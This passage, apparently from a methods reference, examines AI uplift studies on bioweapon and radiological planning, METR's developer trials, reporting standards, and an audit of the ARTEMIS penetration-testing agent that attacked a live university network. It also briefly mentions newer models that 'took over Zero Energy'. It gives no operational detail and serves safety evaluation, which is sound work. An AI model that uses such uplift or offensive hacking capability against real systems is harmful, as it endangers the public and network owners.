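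A task that nobody in the control group can complete also has an advantage, because any success with AI then stands out. Five successes among 77 people with AI and none among 76 without it would have been statistically significant. But researchers would need extensive trial runs to find a task that is impossible with the internet alone and barely possible with AI.

### Why other studies gave different answers

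Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on written and programming tasks in biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of laboratory questions on which AI had beaten most experts, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

The smallest laboratory study was done at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a standard procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur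 by chance about a quarter of the time.

| | Active Site | Zhang and colleagues | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 | 10 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Questions and programming | One laboratory procedure |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours a task | About three days an attempt |
| Control group's help | Internet, with AI blocked | Internet, with AI forbidden | Internet, and an expert when stuck |
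| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% | 20% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% | 60% |

The studies probably got different results mainly because they tested different kinds of work. A novice answering a written question can pass on the model's answer without understanding it, and the models were already good at such questions. In a laboratory, the novice still has to follow the advice by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. The computer-based study also collected answers to many questions from some participants, while Active Site's main outcome was one yes or no for each person after eight weeks.

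The control group's knowledge also mattered. In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that contained the key method. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, so the usual advantage of AI disappeared. The researchers also left out part of this task's instructions by mistake, which may have affected the result, but AI may have helped in the other tasks mainly by finding the right source. Giving everyone the right documents can hide this benefit.

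Expert help affected the Los Alamos result in a similar way. Participants who got stuck could ask a specialist, who offered brief guidance without leading them directly to the next step. This let the researchers watch everyone attempt more of the procedure, but it gave the control group some of the help that AI was supposed to provide. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five people in the control group had also finished, but their account of the attempts adds up to only two.

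They conclude that researchers should seek detailed observations of how people use AI instead of statistical significance. This is sensible for a pilot, because such observations can explain why AI helps or fails. For example, they noticed that an early version of their setup kept telling people to press red buttons that did not exist. But a government that wants to know how many more people could succeed with AI still needs a large trial.

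The computer-based study also assigned conditions less rigorously than Active Site's study did. Ten of its 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of getting a random condition for each task. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in ability, but these participants knew which condition was coming next, and what they learned with AI could have helped them later without it. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a fivefold gain on virology questions.

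### Plans and thresholds

Researchers can't let participants build a weapon, so some studies ask for a written plan and have experts grade it. Anthropic ran such a trial on acquiring biological weapons when it tested its Claude 4 models in 2025. A table of earlier work by Gupta and colleagues gives uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, partly because of the planning trial. OpenAI later reasoned the same way about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

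The exact ratio deserves less weight. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and in a group that small one person can change the ratio greatly. Suppose five people with AI average 60 points, and five without it score 20, 20, 25, 30 and 30. The control average is 25 and the ratio is 2.4. If one of the people who scored 30 had scored 60, the ratio would be 1.9, and a company with a threshold of 2 would reach the opposite conclusion.

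Amazon's study was far larger, with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some planned for a day with only a search engine, others planned with a model from the start, and a third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it the next day. This let Gupta and colleagues measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range in both comparisons.

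They found material uplift only in the radiological scenario, and it did not appear in a retest after Amazon added safeguards. In biology, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of cases, but users' plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift, which suggests that good answers from a model do not necessarily lead to better results from its users.

The test for improved plans lacks a proper control group, because nobody spent the second day revising a plan without the model. Some of any improvement could therefore come from an extra day's work. Requiring plans to pass both comparisons reduces this problem, because extra time can't explain the difference between people who planned with and without the model on the first day. But it also makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect and the two were independent,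 both would detect it only 64% of the time. The finding of no material uplift in biology is therefore less reassuring than you would expect from the number of participants.

### When people refuse to work without AI

A control group can also be flawed because of who agrees to be in it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced software developers who worked on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

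Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers refused to join, and others withheld tasks. One told METR that he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2.

Suppose a developer has four tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, two take 9 hours and two take 2 hours, so the total falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the two tasks on which AI makes little difference, the measured saving is 10%. Assigning the submitted tasks at random can't correct this, because the other two never enter the trial.

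In the second trial, the ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both intervals included no change. METR believes the true saving was probably larger and calls its data very weak evidence of the size. It also had trouble measuring time because some developers did other work while an agent was running. The two trials suggest that AI became more useful to these developers during 2025, but they can't show by how much.

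METR is considering several changes to its study design. Giving all developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding back their own, though the tasks might no longer resemble their ordinary work. Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study would also remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more developers to accept a period without AI.

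Active Site seems to have avoided losing more people from its control group than from its AI group. Thirteen people with AI and twelve without it left early or missed too many sessions. But the participants were novices with no habit of using AI in a laboratory, and they knew from the start that half of them would work without it. Fewer people may be willing to accept that in future trials.

Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they try. During Active Site's trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so disappointment probably did not determine the result. The risk is greater when participants have a stake in the outcome. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied how much AI agents help people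 reproduce published research, and all five participants also co-wrote the paper.

### AI answers in the control group's search results

A control group that has "only the internet" may still get help from AI. Search engines show AI-written answers above their results, many web pages contain AI text, and participants can open a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants can break the rules more easily in such a study than in a drug trial, because the treatment is available to anyone.

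Contamination usually makes uplift look smaller. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 17% succeed with it, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI. The control group's success rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17% = 7.4%, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates falls from 3.4 to 2.3. A study that finds little uplift therefore needs stronger evidence that its control group didn't use AI than a study that finds a lot.

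Active Site provided the computers and phones, and blocked chatbots and AI search answers on the devices and on the network. It also banned study at home. In exit surveys, only 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, each in no more than a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Some AI use may have gone unreported, but it would have had to be much more common than the reported use to conceal a large effect. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust, because they could track only the requests made through their own platform.

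Some restrictions also remove help that a real attacker would have. People in Active Site's trial could read online forums but not post questions or send messages. This rule kept outsiders from doing the participants' work, but it might have made AI look more useful than it would be to someone who could ask an expert online.

Whether AI search answers contaminate the control group depends on which uplift the study measures. If it measures total uplift, the control group should have no AI, which is why Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources". But the 2023 internet no longer exists, and an attacker today would see AI answers in search results. If the study measures the extra uplift from a new model, the control group should have those answers and any older model the attacker could use. Describing the control condition only as "internet access" leaves out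 whether that access includes AI, which can change the result.

The AI group's conditions can change too. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before Active Site's trial ended, and the participants with AI got access to it. This is realistic, but the result can't be attributed to any one model. Paskov and colleagues consider changing models the one problem on their list with little precedent in other fields, since a drug stays the same during a trial. A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the model's version, but that version will be out of date by the end.

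### Would experts gain more than novices?

Critics of novice trials argue that models will help experts in dangerous ways before they help novices, because an expert knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already has the practical skills that Active Site's participants lacked. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed will react too late. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced science degrees.

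The reply is that there are far more novices than experts. The number of extra successful attacks is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by the rise in their chance of success. Suppose AI raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.5% for 100 novices, and from 10% to 30% for two experts. AI then adds 0.4 expected successes in each group. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, so the argument is not grounds for ignoring either group.

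The evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biology experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 without it, although none of the plans was fully workable. The second result shows that experts can gain, so they need testing as well as novices. It doesn't show that experts gain more than novices, because the experts and novices did different exercises.

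Expert trials are harder to run than novice trials. Experts are expensive, and a recent graduate and a professor with twenty years of laboratory experience differ so much that chance could easily produce unequal groups. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and varying which comes first. They also have to define success. A researcher on Active Site's trial, writing for METR, points out that it is easier to check whether a novice completed a known procedure than to judge whether a team of experts designed something new. A trial of new designs could create dangerous knowledge.

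The best group to test next may be people between novices and experts, such as biology graduates who lack one particular skill. They are more numerous than experts and better able than novices to use good advice. If AI makes up for the skill they lack, a trial of complete beginners would not detect that effect.

### Measuring people and AI together

Most of the comparisons earlier in this reference are between AI and people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this focus steers developers towards replacing workers, and that more tests should measure how well people and AI work together. They propose three levels of testing: cheap tests of the model alone, tests with simulated users during product development, and trials with real people before important releases. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* also calls for cheap experiments, on the grounds that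 there is little good data on how long people using AI take to finish a task.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Dividing the score of people with AI by the better of the other two scores shows whether the combination adds anything. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, AI made novices four times as accurate, but their score of 41.3% was barely higher than the 41.1% the models averaged alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%, so the novices made the result much worse.

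Novices with AI scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This seems to be evidence that people and AI can achieve more together, though the true advantage may be smaller because a few participants had found the exam's questions online.

Kulveit and colleagues say that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. On written tasks, however, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. A user can copy the model's answer, and people may learn to do so when it is usually right. For a written task, a cautious evaluator should therefore compare the model's score alone with the score of people using it, and take the higher as an estimate of what a user could achieve. This method doesn't work for laboratory tasks that only a person can carry out.

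Trials with real people are too slow to precede every release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The person who wrote about the trial for METR suggests running one about twice a year and using the results to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. That schedule would not suit open-weight models, because a trial that finished after their release would come too late.

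Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials as spot checks. At present, these predictions would be little better than a guess, because benchmarks suggested that AI would help Active Site's novices far more than it did, and there are too few comparable trials to work out a correction.

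## Reporting the conditions and judging a published comparison

Readers can work out why the uplift studies disagree because the researchers published what their control groups could use. Many comparisons between people and AI lack this detail. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how people and AI differ. The review used a checklist, drawn from research on measurement and AI evaluation, that covers how to design, run and report a baseline.

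Good reporting lets other people correct some mistakes, though it can't repair a bad design. Martínez could recalculate GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam against a different group of candidates because OpenAI had published the score, not just "90th percentile".

### What current guidance asks for

For safety tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks evaluators to list any differences between the test people took and the one the model took, or to explain why they have no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds steps to take before the test, such as defining a correct answer and running a pilot.

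In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. Its three parts cover choosing the objective and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES refers evaluators to the guidance, among other documents, for advice on harnesses and on the isolated environments agents run in. The draft is about automated benchmarks, so someone comparing AI with people will probably need other advice on recruiting and paying participants.

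NIST has also published AI 800-3, which recommends statistical models that can separate differences between questions from chance variation in the answers. It illustrates them with the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies. NIST opened it for comment in November 2026, with a deadline of 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

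### The resource envelope

Emadi proposes reporting every score with a resource envelope, a record of how the system produced it. The envelope lists the resources the system could use and those it used, the information it had, how it chose its answer, when it stopped, and which costs the study counted. The evaluator marks missing figures as unknown and deliberately omitted costs as excluded, and explains how each omission affects the comparison.

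To show how this works, Emadi filled in an envelope for a 2025 paper in which Snell and colleagues compared two ways of getting better answers from a model. The simpler method generates many answers and uses a trained checker to choose one. The new strategy adapts its search to the difficulty of each question and reached the same accuracy with as little as a quarter of the compute.

The envelope showed that this saving left out important uses of compute. The paper didn't count the 2,048 answers the model generated for each question to estimate its difficulty, and it didn't itemise the compute used to train the checkers. Its main result also sorted questions by difficulty using the answer key. A system in ordinary use wouldn't have the key, but the paper also reported a version that didn't use it.

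Suppose the simpler method generates 256 answers to a question, and the new strategy generates 64 after first generating 2,048 to judge the question's difficulty. The new strategy generates 2,112 answers in total, more than eight times as many as the simpler method. If the comparison leaves out the difficulty step, the new strategy appears to save 192 answers. A way of judging difficulty that takes less computation could make the saving real.

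Emadi gives a general rule for such cases. If system A is cheaper than system B by S on the reported costs, and the omitted costs are u_A and u_B, then A remains no more expensive as long as

u_A − u_B ≤ S.

A reader often doesn't need to know the omitted costs exactly, only whether they could plausibly differ by more than S.

### A short reporting form

The table below combines these proposals with the conditions that changed results in earlier cases. The last column lists what a safety test or an uplift study has to add.

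| Entry | What every comparison should state | What a safety test or uplift study adds |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact conclusion the test should support | Safety: the threat actor. Uplift: whether the study measures total or extra uplift |
| System under test | Model version, harness, settings and human help | Safety: which safeguards were on |
| Opponent | Which people or rival system, and who chose the rival's settings | Uplift: what the control group had, including older AI models |
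| People | Number, qualifications, recruitment, pay and practice | Uplift: how researchers assigned people to groups, and how many left each one |
| Budgets | Time, tokens, money and machines, both allowed and used | Safety: what the threat actor could afford |
| Tools | Software, internet access and AI help on each side | Uplift: how researchers checked for AI use in the control group |
| Attempts | Every run, and who or what chose the final answer | Safety: what the attacker would learn from a failure |
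| Scoring | The rules, the judges and any penalty for wrong answers | Uplift: success rates for both groups, not only a ratio |
| Exclusions | Runs, people, tasks and costs left out, and why | Safety: missing features of a real attack, such as defenders |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, and the number of tasks and runs | Both: the smallest effect the study could have detected |

### Auditing the ARTEMIS study

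Penetration testers are security professionals hired to break into an organisation's systems and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten penetration testers with AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. It is a good paper to audit because it lists every finding and its ratings, so readers can recalculate most of the scores.

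ARTEMIS is a harness the researchers built. A supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran one version that used GPT-5 throughout and a mixed-model version that used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched between five supervising models.

According to the abstract, ARTEMIS came second overall and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

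| Contestant | Rank out of 15 | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Tester 2 | 3 | 8 of 8 | 90.0 | |
| Tester 4 | 4 | 13 of 13 | 85.8 | |
| Average of the ten testers | | | 61.2 | $60, from an average salary |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | |

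The two headline figures come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional's salary. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh and scored below the average tester. It beat five of the ten testers, one of them by only 0.2 points.

Comparing the cost of ARTEMIS with a salary may be unfair to ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues paid each tester $2,000 for at least ten hours, or up to $200 an hour. A company that hires outside testers should compare the cost of ARTEMIS with their fees. Salaries and other employment costs are the right comparison only if the company has its own security staff.

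Each valid finding earned points for severity plus points for complexity. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical weakness, 5 for a high one, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informative. Complexity points depended on D, the difficulty of detecting the weakness, and E, the difficulty of exploiting it. They were D + E if the contestant exploited the weakness and D − 0.2E if the contestant only confirmed that it existed. A critical weakness with D = 2 and E = 8 was therefore worth 18 points in total if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

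### Which conditions matched

| Condition | Testers | ARTEMIS | Which side it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A standard virtual machine and a student-level account | The same | Neither |
| Time | Up to 10 hours of active work over four days | The first 10 hours of a 16-hour run | Neither, on paper |
| Workers | One person | Up to eight sub-agents at once, 2.8 on average | ARTEMIS |
| Interface | Browser and command line | Command line only | Mostly the testers |
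| Instructions | Do what gives a client the best value | Find and exploit every weakness | Probably ARTEMIS |
| Wrong reports | No penalty | No penalty | ARTEMIS, which made more of them |
| AI help | Instructions neither allow nor forbid it | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Defenders | IT staff approved actions they would normally block | The same | Neither, but unlike a real attack |

The difference in interface favored the testers in one case and ARTEMIS in another. Eight of the ten testers found a serious weakness that was easy to reach through a graphical screen, and ARTEMIS missed it. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that modern browsers would not open, while the testers gave up on it.

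Preparation is harder to assess. Tester 1, who finished first, had done a lot of scouting before receiving the study's machine, and the extra time may have helped. The researchers also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after studying Tester 2's run, but it is unclear whether the ranked runs used that version. If they did, the developers had already learned from Tester 2's work on the same network, and Tester 2 finished only 5.2 points behind ARTEMIS.

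The appendix also lists four valid findings from a run labelled A0, which does not appear in the ranking. Under the study's formula, A0 would have scored at most 47 points, and seven of the testers scored more than that. If A0 was an earlier run of ARTEMIS, readers need to know why the researchers left it out.

The comparison between AI systems was less even than the one with people. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, although it had time to do more. This is a weakness of that harness for such work, but the scores don't show how well GPT-5 would have done in Codex if something had kept it going. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to the strength of the models. However, the versions had different supervisors as well as different sub-agents, so the gap can't be attributed to one model. On a separate set of hacking exercises, with the same harness for both,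 GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 46% to 35%.

### How secure was second place?

Based on the published ratings, a small change in scoring would have moved ARTEMIS from second place to third. The mixed-model version's complexity score implies that it confirmed two weaknesses without exploiting them. Both were rated critical, and together they earned 17.2 of its 95.2 points. If the judges had rated both as high instead, ARTEMIS would have scored 89.2 and come third. A three-point penalty for each rejected report would also have put it third.

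Tester 4's severity score is also unexplained. It is 64 in the ranking, but the ratings in the appendix add up to 72. The researchers may have counted two closely related findings as one. If every finding counts, Tester 4's total rises to at least 93.8. If the complexity points for one finding are missing too, the total could be as high as 99.8, which would beat ARTEMIS.

Even without the two unexploited weaknesses, ARTEMIS would have scored 78.0, well ahead of the fifth-placed entry's 68.4. The result therefore supports a narrower version of the headline claim, that in a ten-hour test without active defenders, the better version of ARTEMIS performed at about the level of the top three professionals and beat the other seven. Each version has only one run in the ranking, so another run might have gone quite differently. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful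 statistical tests.

The study doesn't support the claim that a cheap agent can replace a top tester, because the cheap version was not the one that did well. It also can't show how ARTEMIS would do in an ordinary penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. The study's models date from 2025, and the newer models that took over Zero Energy are much better at attacking networks.

### Does an unmatched condition matter?

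No comparison matches every condition, so the designer has to find out whether the remaining differences could have changed the result. The most direct way is to rerun the comparison with one condition changed. Lin and colleagues did this with four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS five levels of hints, with up to two hours at each level, and it found every weakness at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it.

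But the results were erratic. ARTEMIS found one weakness when it was given a medium hint and when it was told only which machine to examine, but not when it was given the most detailed hint. It had only one try at each level, so chance probably played a large part. A rerun needs enough attempts in each condition to distinguish the condition's effect from ordinary variation.

Nobody can rerun the main comparison on the same network, because the university fixed the weaknesses before the paper came out. The researchers hope to build copies of such networks, which would let others repeat the test with different time limits or models.

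Another approach is to handicap the winner. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its rival's thinking time, so a modest hardware advantage could not explain its win. For ARTEMIS, the handicap would be less time, to offset its use of several workers at once. With an average of 2.8 sub-agents, it would have done about ten hours of combined work in the first three and a half hours. The researchers recorded when each finding came in, so they could recalculate the ranking at that point without another run. If ARTEMIS still came near the top, parallel work would not be the main reason for its success. If it dropped, the test would be less informative, since a single sub-agent with ten hours might have made better use of what it had learned.

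When a rerun is impossible, the designer can estimate the largest effect the condition could have had and compare it with the lead. For example, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS appears to save about $42 an hour compared with a salaried tester. But a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, and the reported cost leaves this out. By Emadi's rule, the saving disappears if supervision costs over $42 an hour more than the omitted costs of employing a tester, such as benefits and office space. The mixed-model version saves only about $1 an hour, so almost any supervision could make it more expensive than the tester.

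When several conditions are unmatched, the designer can save money by first changing all of them in the loser's favour at once. If the winner still wins clearly, the designer may not need to test them separately. If the result changes, separate tests can show which condition was responsible, though some conditions may matter only in combination.

### Is full reporting too expensive?

Some evaluators object that they can't afford all these checks. Agent tests are already expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Repeating every attempt with a second harness would roughly double that cost, and repeating a trial with human participants can cost far more.

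This is a good objection to repeating every test, but it is weak as a reason not to describe the conditions. An evaluator has to choose a token limit and a number of attempts to run the test, so writing them down takes very little effort. The review of developers' safety reports found many easy improvements, because developers could include the kinds of details that their competitors already published. Emadi also bases the amount of reporting on the claim, so a study that makes no claims about cost does not need a full account of development spending.

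An evaluator can limit reruns to the condition most likely to change the conclusion and to a sample of the tasks. The average attempt in the project described by Hugging Face cost less than $2, so repeating 500 average attempts in another harness would cost about $900. However, the cost of a full benchmark run varied by a factor of about 10,000 between benchmarks. An evaluator who can't afford a rerun can still bound the effect or mark it as unknown.

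### What should stay secret

Developers and governments also have reasons to withhold details. A harness may be a trade secret, published questions can end up in training data, and a full record of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Governments also keep some testing rules private. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

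Most entries in the reporting form don't reveal such information. A reader can learn that a model had 100 million tokens, ten attempts and no internet access without learning how to attack anything. ARC Prize publishes its scoring rules while keeping some of its games private. Publishing the rules may let developers prepare for a test's format, but it also lets outsiders judge whether the test was too easy.

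The ARTEMIS paper shows how much researchers can disclose about a sensitive test. It hides the testers' names and the network addresses, and the university fixed the weaknesses first. The researchers also released ARTEMIS itself, which is more contentious because attackers can use it too. They argue that defenders need affordable tools, that similar tools already exist, and that open code lets others check the work and gives regulators evidence. The argument about similar tools is weaker if the new one is much better. By their own account, ARTEMIS did much better on the live network than the existing harnesses they tested, so the added risk may be larger than they suggest. A reader can judge whether the comparison was fair from the budgets, scores and findings, without the attack code.

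Some conditions are important but dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that got a model to help with a weapon. An evaluator can show these to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's judgement of whether the elicitation was strong enough. The evaluator should also state which details were withheld and whether they probably made the test easier or harder than a real attack. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or a weak test.
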